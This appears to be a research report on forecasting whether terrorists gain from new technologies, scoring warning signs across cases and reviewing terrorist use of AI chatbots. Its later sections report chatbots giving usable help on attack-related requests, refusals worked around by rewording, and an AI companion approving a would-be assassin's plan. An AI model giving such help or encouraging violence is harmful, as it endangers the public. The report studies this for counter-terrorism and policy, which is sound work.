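Other theories start with the people. Brian Jackson, who later led RAND's study of drones, borrowed from research on how companies take up new technology. His *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001) lists influences such as a group's leadership, money, skilled people, age, surroundings and outside contacts. He separates the decision to seek a technology from the obstacles to absorbing it. A group can want a technology, pay for it and still never get it to work, as happened to al-Qaeda with anthrax.

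Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested a related idea on suicide bombing, which is more a tactic than a technology but spreads in a similar way. The materials are cheap, at $150 by a widely cited estimate. The organisational demands are much greater, because a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and then replace them. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

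Horowitz expected older groups to adopt the tactic less often because their members had built careers on other methods. He compared 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. The estimated probability of adoption for religious groups was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years and fell to 15 percent by year 22. For other groups, it never exceeded 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference.

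Horowitz's most useful lesson for forecasters is to study the groups that did not adopt a tactic as well as those that did, because a trait that all adopters share may be just as common among the others. The political scientist Robert Pape had studied only groups that used suicide attacks, and concluded that foreign occupation drove them to it. Horowitz added groups that never used them, including the IRA and the Basque group ETA. He used a nationalist cause as a stand-in for a sense of occupation, and found that it no longer predicted which groups used suicide attacks.

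Horowitz's own result is disputed. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, found that suicide terrorism no longer supported the theory once they had dealt with problems in the research design. Their later *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* explains that he had measured each group's age by counting back from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks, 18 had formed after 11 September 2001, perhaps in order to use them. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how much each group stood to gain from the tactic, his effect was no longer significant in seven of nine models.

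That measure was the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which seems fair. But his objection doesn't answer their best point. A list of the groups that used a tactic doesn't show whether the other groups were unable to use it or didn't want to, and the same problem applies to biological weapons.

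Outside contacts probably matter as well. The Council of Europe cites research finding that most successful drone attacks by armed groups involved groups with ties to a state. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, separates factors inside a group from enablers outside it.

### Failure as a first step

A third approach follows a technology over time. In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019) describe a curve with four phases. First, terrorists try a new technology and mostly fail. In the iteration phase, companies improve the product for their customers, which also helps the terrorists. In the breakthrough phase, terrorists succeed much more often. Finally, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and they and the terrorists keep adapting to each other.

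In *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) apply their technology adoption curve to drones. Aum Shinrikyo's remote-controlled helicopter crashed the second time the cult tried to use it. Rezwan Ferdaus's 2011 plan, which relied on a commercial autopilot, belongs to the second phase. The breakthrough began around 2014 with cheap quadcopters, and by 2018 there were 155 manufacturers of counter-drone systems. Writing about the printed guns that jammed in Halle, Gartenstein-Ross and his colleagues advised against being reassured by such failures, and later printed guns did work better.

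The curve is hard to use for forecasting because a failure belongs to its first phase only if a breakthrough follows, and nobody knows at the time whether one will. Aum's biological weapons failed in the early 1990s, and no terrorist has had a breakthrough with biological weapons since. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues say that the curve is a frequent pattern and not a law, but terrorists succeeded in both of their case studies, social media and drones. To estimate a probability from the pattern, we would need to know what share of early failures led to breakthroughs.

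Groups can also lose skills they have gained. Islamic State engineers made their car bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error, but the quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the deaths of so many of the engineers. The materials and the written knowledge presumably remained.

### Ten cases and eight signs

Horowitz's lesson was to count the cases where nothing happened. The technologies in the preceding sections make this possible, though only on a small scale. Splitting them finely helps, because drones in Iraq and drones in Europe had different outcomes, and so did encrypted messages and messages hidden in pictures. The theories and the history suggest eight signs:

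- Market: the public can already buy or download a working product.
- Combat: an armed group has used it repeatedly in the kind of place the forecast covers.
- Trainers: a terrorist organisation has assigned people to develop it or to teach it.
- Feedback: users can try it, see what went wrong and try again without much risk of arrest.
- Experts: specialists with no link to terrorism have shown that it works.
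- Intent: terrorists have said or shown that they want it.
- Failed plot: at least one attempt has failed.
- Alarm: officials or journalists have warned about it.

"Regular use" in the table means more than isolated attempts. A "gain" means the technology made terrorists noticeably better at something that matters to an attack, which is the third rung or higher on the ladder of outcomes.

| Case | Regular use | Gain | Market | Combat | Trainers | Feedback | Experts | Intent | Failed plot | Alarm |
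|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in war zones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted messaging | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote coaching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones in Western attacks | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden images | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
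| Written manuals | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Printed guns in the West | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberterrorism | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these judgements are open to dispute. Remote coaching is the most doubtful gain. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues count it as a breakthrough and cite the Brussels bombings of 2016, but that network included men trained in person in Syria. The Ansbach bombing the same year is better evidence. When the bomber lost his nerve outside a music festival, his handler texted him to walk to a nearby restaurant instead, and he then blew himself up at a wine bar. The Islamic State had also made coaching a formal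 job, with each coach responsible for particular nationalities and languages.

Printed guns could arguably get the opposite answer, but any gain for European plotters is hard to measure. Chemical weapons count as "no" because, although they injured many people, terrorists killed far more with ordinary bombs.

Some of the signs were also hard to score. Cyberterrorism gets a "no" for market because, although anyone can buy a computer, a tool for shutting down a power station is not a consumer product. Encrypted messages and hidden messages both get a "yes" for feedback, although senders can see only whether a message arrives, not whether the police have read it. Changing both scores to "no" would hardly change the result.

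For the three gains, a sign counts only if it appeared before the gain was clear, while for the other cases any sign that appeared by late 2026 counts. Signs therefore had longer to appear in the other cases, which makes most signs look slightly weaker than they are.

### How much a sign should move a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign points to an outcome:

Likelihood ratio = (share of gains that had the sign) ÷ (share of non-gains that had the sign)

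A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information. Above 1 it favours a gain, and below 1 it counts against one.

Take an imaginary sign that was present in 3 of 3 gains and 2 of 6 non-gains. The raw ratio is 1 ÷ 0.33, or 3. With so few cases the raw figures are too confident, since nobody should conclude from three gains that every future gain will have the sign. Add-one smoothing corrects for this by applying Laplace's rule to each group:

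Gains: (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8

Non-gains: (2 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.375

Ratio: 0.8 ÷ 0.375 = about 2.1

In the table, trainers were present in 3 of 3 gains and 2 of 7 non-gains. Adding one to each count and two to each total gives rates of 0.8 and 0.333, a ratio of 2.4.

To use this figure, a forecaster converts a probability into odds, multiplies the odds by it and converts the result back. Suppose the starting probability of a gain is 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. If a terrorist organisation has trainers, the odds become 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, or a probability of about 38 percent. If a thorough search finds none, the ratio is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.3, and the probability falls to about 7 percent, so the sign is useful but not conclusive either way.

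The ratio is also sensitive to single cases. Without the hidden images, the counts are 3 of 3 and 2 of 6, the same as for the imaginary sign, and the ratio drops from 2.4 to 2.1. Without chemical weapons, it rises to 3.2. It is 1.9 if remote coaching is not counted as a gain, and 1.8 if printed guns are. The ratio for combat is far less stable. It is 1.8 on the full table, but leaving out drones in war zones lowers it to 1.1, which makes the sign almost worthless, and leaving out chemical weapons raises it to 3.2, the best in the table.

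### Ranking the signs

The table below gives two ratios for each sign, the first for a gain and the second for regular use. Three of the ten cases were gains, and six saw regular use.

| Sign | Gains with it | Non-gains with it | Ratio for a gain | Ratio for regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Market | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Combat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
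| Feedback | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Failed plot | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Intent | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Alarm | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Trainers are the strongest sign of a gain, and the only one of the top three signs that points to a gain more than to mere use. This fits Jackson's distinction between seeking a technology and absorbing it. The exceptions are chemical and biological weapons, which organisations worked on for years with little result. A dedicated unit shows that a group is serious, but the task may still be too hard.

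A mass market for a technology mainly predicts that terrorists will use it, not that it will make them much more dangerous. Terrorists used online manuals and printed guns because anyone could get them, but these made them only slightly more dangerous, if at all. The lack of a mass market is still a useful sign that a technology won't help terrorists much, because all three gains came from technologies that the public could get. Groups supplied by a state are an exception, since Iran's allies got their long-range drones from Iran rather than on the open market.

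Repeated use in combat should rank high among the early signs, mainly because a group that uses a weapon every week has already solved the problems that defeat beginners. The sign's ratio is a weaker reason to rank it high. Repeated use is evidence mainly about the place where it happens. The Islamic State's drone bombings in 2017 were excellent evidence about the next battle in Iraq but poor evidence about Europe, where officials treated them as a preview of attacks there.

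Feedback has a lower ratio than the history of printed guns suggests, partly because the table records whether users could learn from their mistakes, not whether they did. Hackers can practise in private as much as they like, but few terrorists seem to have done so. A forecaster should look for people who are actually testing something and correcting it.

A single failed plot is weak evidence that a gain is coming. Three of the eight cases with a failed attempt led to a gain, compared with three of all ten cases. This is a rough answer to the question that the four-phase curve leaves open. Failed plots predict regular use better, but partly because a failed plot is already a kind of use. Repeated failures in which the same people get visibly closer to success would be more worrying, but the table doesn't separate these from isolated failures.

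The remaining signs did not distinguish gains from other cases. Terrorists say they want most technologies. The Council of Europe report notes that their propaganda often refers to drone attacks on Europe, including one on the 2024 Paris Olympics, but none of these attacks took place. Experts can nearly always show that a technology works, but they have laboratories, time and no fear of arrest. The ratio of 0.7 comes from a single case, remote coaching, for which nobody had staged a demonstration, so it does not mean that a demonstration makes a gain less likely.

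Alarm was present in all ten cases because we chose technologies that people had warned about. Its ratio is therefore 1 before smoothing, which lowers it to 0.9. To find out whether alarm predicts anything, we would have to include technologies that nobody warned about.

When several signs appear together, it is safer to use the strongest sign's ratio and adjust it a little for the others than to multiply all the ratios. A group that holds territory tends to have trainers, combat and feedback for the same reason, so multiplying their ratios (2.4 × 1.8 × 1.4, or about 6) would count one fact three times.

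### Were the signs really visible beforehand?

Researchers who classify past cases already know how they ended, so they tend to find the signs they expect. Islamic State coaches look like an organised unit partly because we know what they did. If they had achieved nothing, the same people might look like a few fighters with phones. Horowitz warned that researchers have to measure a group's capacity before the innovation appears. Otherwise the theory becomes circular, since groups are judged capable because they succeeded.

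Even if the cases were coded honestly, the link between trainers and real gains could be luck. Five of the ten cases had trainers. If trainers made no difference, all three gains would still fall among those five one time in twelve. But the table tests eight signs. If each was present in five cases and they were independent of each other, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one would do as well as trainers did by chance.

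Combinations of signs are even more likely to fit the cases by chance. Trainers and a mass market occurred together in all three gains and in none of the seven other cases, which gives a ratio of 7.2. This might be a real pattern, but eight signs make 28 pairs, so it would not be very surprising if one pair fitted all ten cases by accident.

The table alone therefore can't justify putting trainers first. Better reasons come from evidence that doesn't depend on the table. Plots that included a veteran did better in Hegghammer's comparison. The quality of the car bombs in Mosul fell when the engineers died. After Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon in 1992, Hezbollah apparently trained some of them, and Hamas took up suicide bombing. Each could have another explanation, but all three support the same conclusion.

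The signs can also be tested on cases that were not used to choose them, such as virtual currencies. In 2014 a US Navy document warned that these would make terrorist finance faster and harder to trace, and Canada had already begun to tighten its rules. Anyone could buy them, but the known terrorist effort was mostly appeals for donations, with little sign of trainers. By 2025 the Council of Europe found that terrorists' use of them had risen gradually, with nothing like the effect the Navy had expected, because their value swings and they are hard to turn into cash in some places. In 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues had correctly predicted that such limits would not entirely disappear within five years.

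Suicide bombing, a second case, was a clear gain. Horowitz cites Pape's finding that suicide attacks made up 3 percent of terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost 48 percent of the deaths. Groups such as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka had special units and training for it, but it was not a consumer product. Vehicle attacks, a third case, were also a real gain, though the signs were reversed. Anyone can hire a lorry, and the attacker in Nice needed no trainer.

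With these three cases added, trainers were present in 4 of 5 gains and 2 of 8 non-gains, and the ratio stays at 2.4. The ratio for a mass market falls from 1.8 to 1.4. The attractive pair of signs now misses two of the five gains, and its ratio falls from 7.2 to 5.7. The presence of trainers, the best sign, matters for weapons that take skill. The lorry attack suggests ignoring it for a method that any driver already knows, because a forecaster who waited for signs of training would be too late.

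The outcomes of these three cases were already known, so the cases are a weaker test of the early signs than they appear. A better test would give several raters a file on each technology that ends before the outcome, with names removed where possible, and would include technologies that never made the news. Before learning the outcome, the raters would record which signs were present and estimate the probability that the technology would give terrorists real gains. If they disagreed about whether a sign was present, it would need a clearer definition before anyone used it in a forecast.

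## What terrorists have done with AI so far

There has been far less time to test warnings about AI than warnings about drones or encryption. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, in November 2022, and most of the public evidence of terrorists using chatbots to prepare attacks appeared in 2025 and 2026. Experts had already made predictions by then, so we can make an early check of their accuracy.

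### What experts expected

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremist material online, described the uses of AI it had found as early experimentation. The following year Pool Re, which supports terrorism insurance for British businesses, expected terrorists to adopt AI gradually, depending partly on their own views of it, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re launches report on terrorist exploitation of Artificial Intelligence*.

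Terrorists' use of AI seemed to have changed little by September 2025. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) called adoption "largely ad hoc and experimental". The Islamic State's Afghan branch had drawn attention in 2024 with news bulletins read by an AI-generated presenter, but such bulletins had not become routine. Only about 2 percent of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities featured AI-generated content in the first five months of 2025.

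Wells found this slowness hard to explain, because organised criminals had the same free tools and were already using them for large-scale fraud. Ideological objections might explain some of the difference, and terrorists may also have had less to gain. As far as Wells could tell, no public case showed AI giving an attacker something that would have been hard to get another way.

Other assessments published in the spring and summer of 2026 were similar. The CSIS brief, which expected "cumulative" effects, agreed with researchers who thought that warnings about AI and terrorism often rest on imagined disasters rather than what terrorists are known to have done. Sceptics had good arguments. A chatbot can research a target faster than a person with a search engine, but terrorists could already do the research. Jihadists who prize religious authority might not trust a machine built by unbelievers,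 and anyone who feared surveillance might not trust a company's servers. Many people in the countries with the worst terrorism are offline. In Chad, only about 13 percent of people used the internet in 2025.

Broekaert and Clarke were less sure that terrorists had made little use of AI. They agreed that AI had so far mostly sped up existing work, and found little evidence that AI propaganda had brought in more recruits. But they warned that the small number of documented plots reflected how little researchers could see, since many foiled plots never become public. They also thought it "almost certain" that more Islamic State sympathisers would ask chatbots for advice on attacks.

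### What the Islamic State published

The Islamic State's own publications gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. Broekaert and Clarke trace the group's public guidance on AI to August 2023, when an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. In March 2024, after Islamic State gunmen attacked a concert hall in Moscow, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack. Other supporters then argued about whether they were allowed to use such tools. In later videos, some supporters blurred the artificial presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on images of living beings.

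In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, the Afghan branch's magazine, told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty. It soon retracted this as a mistake, and some researchers think ridicule from other jihadists was the reason. The rest of the article stayed up, and the next issue had more advice, most of it bland, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business. Neither article discussed planning attacks, and Broekaert and Clarke thought both showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

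Supporters went further in their chatrooms, where some asked about explosives and code for cyberattacks. Broekaert and Clarke found many more ideas than results there. It would have been reasonable to conclude from all this material that the Islamic State was enthusiastic about AI but not very good at using it.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The Islamic State's network taught something quite different in private. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, about their use of AI. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, one of which is the Islamic State's West African branch. She published her findings on 10 July 2026, the same day as the CSIS brief, so Byman and Subrahmanian could not have taken them into account.

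Juelich held 57 interviews, all face to face, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Former fighters seldom talk about such things to strangers. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but said it still took a lot of trust-building (MCAC, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026).

According to the accounts in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives repeatedly visited the Islamic State faction's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. In Chow (2026), *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, a former commander recalls a workshop in 2023 or 2024 where dozens of members gathered around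 a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" coached them. The trainers also supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped with problems afterwards. Members of the rival faction said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

Both factions then created specialist AI units behind the front line. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit, who consulted the chatbot and sent back advice. The units kept paid subscriptions to several services, and between them the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots refused some requests, but former members described the refusals as manageable. That is plausible, because when Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, about a third of the responses gave usable help.

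Former members described using AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, they used it to identify captured military equipment, find faults in weapons and work on explosive devices. During operations they used it to get suggestions for changing tactics, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One said using AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and had lost 60 of them, but had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

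The reviews and fault-finding matter most for the argument about tacit knowledge, because a manual can't respond to a report of failure and the remote coaches described earlier could do so for only a few recruits at a time. A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This is the first public evidence that a terrorist organisation has routinely used chatbots for feedback. It is also evidence that the factions used AI alongside human teachers, since visiting trainers taught them to use it and they went on asking those trainers for help.

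The advice terrorists got from AI was not always good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* relays an account in which fighters practised motorcycle jumps on AI's advice, and eighteen died in training while eight succeeded.

### How much AI helped Boko Haram

The interviews are strong evidence of adoption. Members of two rival factions described similar training and similar units, and they would have had little reason to invent the same story together. Boko Haram clearly reached use, the second rung on the ladder of outcomes.

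The evidence for the third rung, better performance, is weaker. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have failed without it. She relied on what people remembered, sometimes years later. Former members may exaggerate the group's skill, play down their own part or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. The 57 interviews were also with only 27 people, whom she reached through her contacts, so they can't show how common AI use was across the group. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Chow reports AI use as late as mid-2025, so some accounts of that year may be second-hand.

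Even if every account is accurate, Boko Haram might have done much the same without AI. It bombed the United Nations building in Abuja in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so it did not need a chatbot to make bombs. A commander who loses 60 of 200 men also has an obvious reason to try smaller attacks. The operatives who travelled to Nigeria to teach the use of chatbots could have taught tactics or bomb-making on the same visits, and former members might have credited the chatbots with what the operatives taught them.

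Still, AI probably improved both factions' performance. Both kept paying for it and assigned people to it, and commanders at war have little patience for tools that waste their time. The size of the improvement is unknown. A useful test would compare units whose commanders attended the training with units whose commanders did not, before and after the sessions.

Other people have described Juelich's findings in stronger terms than she did. Byman wrote in the editor's note to her December article that Boko Haram used AI to "make itself more deadly", but nobody has shown that the group killed more people because of AI.

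### The years when nobody knew

The training began in 2023, and the public learned of it in July 2026, two and a half to three and a half years later. Wells's September 2025 assessment was a fair summary of the public evidence, but by then Boko Haram had been using AI for at least a year. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* had warned that the full effects of AI on terrorism might take years to observe, and in this case even its adoption took years to become public.

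The delay makes the early signs in the previous section less useful. Trainers, the strongest sign, were present almost from the start, but a forecaster who searched public sources in 2025 would have found little evidence of them beyond reports of classes for propagandists. Using the ratios in that section, the forecaster would have lowered a 20 percent chance of a real gain to about 7 percent instead of raising it to about 38 percent. Failing to find a sign is good evidence that it is absent only if the search would probably have found it, and hardly anyone was asking people who had been inside such groups.

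Sharing information better might shorten the delay. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the evidence. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company staff could combine it. She said of interviews like Juelich's, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect." Companies could check what the former members said against their own records of who used which service, if they still have them.

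### Plots in Europe and North America

Evidence about lone attackers and small cells comes mainly from police and prosecutors. In October 2026 ICCT researchers reported in *Tell me how to make a bomb* that at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 had involved generative AI. They analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had helped, and left out the many more cases in which extremists used AI only for propaganda.

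Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, report that plotters used AI to learn about matters ranging from security to explosives, to create pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. The instruction and planning help resemble what a remote coach gave a recruit. The pictures probably had more to do with fantasy or motivation than with skill.

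Neither collection can show that AI made plots more successful, because both contain only plots that involved AI, with no others for comparison. Horowitz found the same mistake in studies of suicide bombing. The totals are also small compared with the 58 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that Europol counted in the European Union in 2024 alone.

The number of terrorism cases involving AI will probably rise whether or not AI helps anyone. Wells pointed out that as more people use chatbots instead of search engines, investigators will find chatbot use in more terrorism cases. Suppose police uncover 50 plots a year and AI adds nothing to any of them. If the share of plotters who use a chatbot in daily life grows from 10 to 60 percent, the number of plots involving AI grows from 5 to 30. To find out whether AI helps, researchers would have to compare similar plotters who did and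 did not use it and see which group got further.

The table below lists the best-known public cases, which give some idea of how such plots end. It differs from ICCT's list and combines cases from Wells, Broekaert and Clarke, the CSIS brief, and Bunker, Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GEN AI) ISR, Mission Planning, and IED Creation*. Several of the attackers were probably not terrorists in the usual sense.

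| Case | Reported use of AI | How it ended | Basis for the AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Research on explosives | Only the attacker died | Police statement |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Smart glasses for viewing the target | Driver killed 14 people with a truck | FBI statement |
| Tallahassee, April 2025 | Questions about guns and tactics | Gunman killed two people | Reported chat records |
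| Vienna, April 2025 | Questions about explosives | Arrest, with no imminent plot | Chat records |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Only the attacker died | Criminal complaint |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Manifesto and preparation | Attacker stabbed three pupils, who survived | Reported investigation |
| New York, June 2025 | Help with a homemade device | Nobody hurt | Suspect's own claim |
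| Delhi, November 2025 | Learning about rockets | Car bomb killed more than a dozen people | Charge sheet |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Conversations about violence and guns | School shooting | Chats OpenAI had flagged |
| Montréal, August 2026 | Possible attack planning | Arrest before any attack | Police allegation |

In eight of the ten cases the attacker went ahead, but this doesn't mean that most plots involving AI succeed. After a completed attack, police search every device the attacker owned and reporters ask what they found, while authorities may never publish the details of a plot they stopped early.

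In the European and North American cases, the only weapons that killed anyone other than the attacker were a truck and guns, which need little technical instruction. A chatbot's advice could have made the most difference with the explosive devices, but those killed no bystanders. The New Orleans attack barely belongs in the table, because the driver could have scouted the street with any phone camera. The table contains no clear example of AI helping someone in the West build a working bomb, but it has too few cases to rule out that this will happen.

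### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself in a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the fireworks and fuel in the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. A week later police said that he had used ChatGPT to prepare. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The company had an interest in saying so, but the police did not identify anything he could have learned only from the chatbot. He also belonged to the army's special forces, so he was not a beginner.

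The case shows little more than that the attacker used AI. He died, so there was no trial, and the FBI said the incident appeared to be a suicide. Wells doubts that it was terrorism.

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is a clearer case of terrorism, and the FBI called it that. The bomber died and four other people were injured. In a criminal complaint against a second man, federal prosecutors alleged that the bomber had looked up explosives with an AI chat program. They also alleged that the second man had sent the bomber chemicals and stayed at the bomber's home, where the two experimented together. The second man died in custody within weeks of his arrest, so the case never went to trial.

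If the complaint is right, the Palm Springs bomber had a chatbot, materials and a human partner at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the chatbot's effect. The same problem arises with the Sydney brothers, whose controller sent them both parts and advice. Without the chatbot, the bomber would still have had the chemicals and someone to work with, but losing the partner might have left him with only the chatbot's answers. The Palm Springs case may reach the third rung, but nothing in the public record establishes that it does.

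The Delhi attack was by far the deadliest of the three. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort, and India's National Investigation Agency later blamed a cell linked to al-Qaeda. According to the CSIS brief, the agency's May 2026 charge sheet reportedly alleges that the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. In July 2026, McElroy (2026) reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that Tech Against Terrorism had found that the cell researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the explosion.

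The Delhi case is good evidence that members of an organised cell sought technical help from AI, but weak evidence that the attack depended on it. The charge sheet sets out what investigators believe they can prove, and is not a court's finding. Even if the charge sheet is accurate, the AI advice it describes concerned a rocket, and a car bomb killed the victims. The accused had also been watching YouTube, which could have supplied some of the same instruction. Shortly before the explosion, police had announced the seizure of almost three tonnes of explosive material from the alleged network. People able to gather that much had resources that did not come from a chatbot.

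### Encouragement and evidence

A chatbot can also encourage an attacker who needs no technical help. In the clearest case, which predates ChatGPT, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth, and in 2023 a British court jailed him for treason. The court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion he treated as a girlfriend, and that it had responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin.

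Unlike most of the cases above, Chail's went through a court. He had already tried to join the armed forces to get closer to the royal family before he began talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. It may have strengthened his resolve, as a remote coach might have done, but it is impossible to say whether he would have given up without it.

Talking to a chatbot can also expose a plotter. In Vienna, investigators found an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser's violent fantasies in his ChatGPT records. OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations before the shooting, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to act on them properly. Search engines leave traces too, but a long conversation can reveal much more about what someone intends. A lone attacker has to weigh the chatbot's help against that risk. If companies and police respond well to such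 warnings, commercial chatbots could even hinder attackers more than they help them.

### Which expectations held up

By 2024 both factions of Boko Haram were using AI for operations, contrary to the belief that terrorists were adopting it slowly and mainly for propaganda. Religious doubts did not stop the factions, though sceptics had expected such doubts to slow adoption. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Poor internet access also mattered less than sceptics had expected, because a few people with laptops could answer questions for everyone else. Whether other groups have done the same is unknown, but the foreign trainers who visited Nigeria may well have visited other places too.

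There is also less reason than before to expect AI to mostly benefit lone actors. The CSIS brief predicted that lower-level attackers would improve modestly, and they do use chatbots. But the best evidence of improvement comes from an organised group that already had weapons, territory and experienced fighters. Such a group can test advice, notice when it is wrong and ask again, while a lone attacker may get only one attempt.

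The evidence so far fits the prediction that change would be cumulative rather than revolutionary, although, as noted in the first section, almost any evidence would. Boko Haram used AI to improve conventional attacks. Some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, but Juelich found no sign that the group had moved beyond conventional ones. No public case has clearly reached the fourth rung, an attack that would have failed without AI.

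AI could still raise the death toll without reaching that rung. If a group kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes its attacks 5 percent deadlier, that adds 50 deaths a year. Lone attackers who together kill 10 people a year would have to become six times as deadly to add as many. The CSIS brief makes a similar point about capable groups that already carry out many attacks. But a 5 percent rise would be very hard to detect, because the number of people an insurgency kills can change by much more than that from one year to the next.

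## What tests and trials of AI models can predict

Nobody can observe how the Palm Springs bombing would have gone without the chatbot, but researchers can give a chatbot to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare how they do. Most tests of AI are less ambitious. Some record only whether a model answers a dangerous question, and others check whether the answer adds anything to what a web search would find. Very few measure whether people do better at a real task, which is the only direct evidence of uplift. A model that answers every question gives no uplift if its answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere, or if the person asking can't carry them out.

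### Answers to dangerous questions

Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models for the benchmark announced in its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports more than 2,300 requests, with 32 percent of answers usable. These totals cover all the models together, so each model received only about 90 requests.

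The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. If none of those refusals contained usable help, about three-quarters of the remaining responses did (32 of the other 43 percent). The other quarter were presumably too vague, too inaccurate or too familiar to count, so counting only refusals would have overstated the help available.

Tech Against Terrorism graded the responses itself, counting only help beyond what a competent person could gather from equivalent web searches in a similar amount of time. This is a sensible baseline, but the grade is still a judgement about a piece of text. The organisation also campaigns for tests of this kind and offers to work with developers on them, so it has an interest in the result.

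It describes its figures as a conservative minimum, with some reason. The test covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list, in English only, and allowed one question with no follow-up, whereas a real user can keep asking. Models complied with the same technical request 17 percent of the time in one wording and 42 percent in another. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, told DW that he worries far more about a bomb-making coach than a manual, but a test of single questions can't measure coaching.

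The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four popular chatbots. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information they provided was not new, but they assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

Saving time is a form of uplift, but it may not change whether an attack succeeds. The terrorism researcher Rueben Dass told DW that an attack's success depends on many things. He expected more attacks involving AI but did not expect AI to make them succeed.

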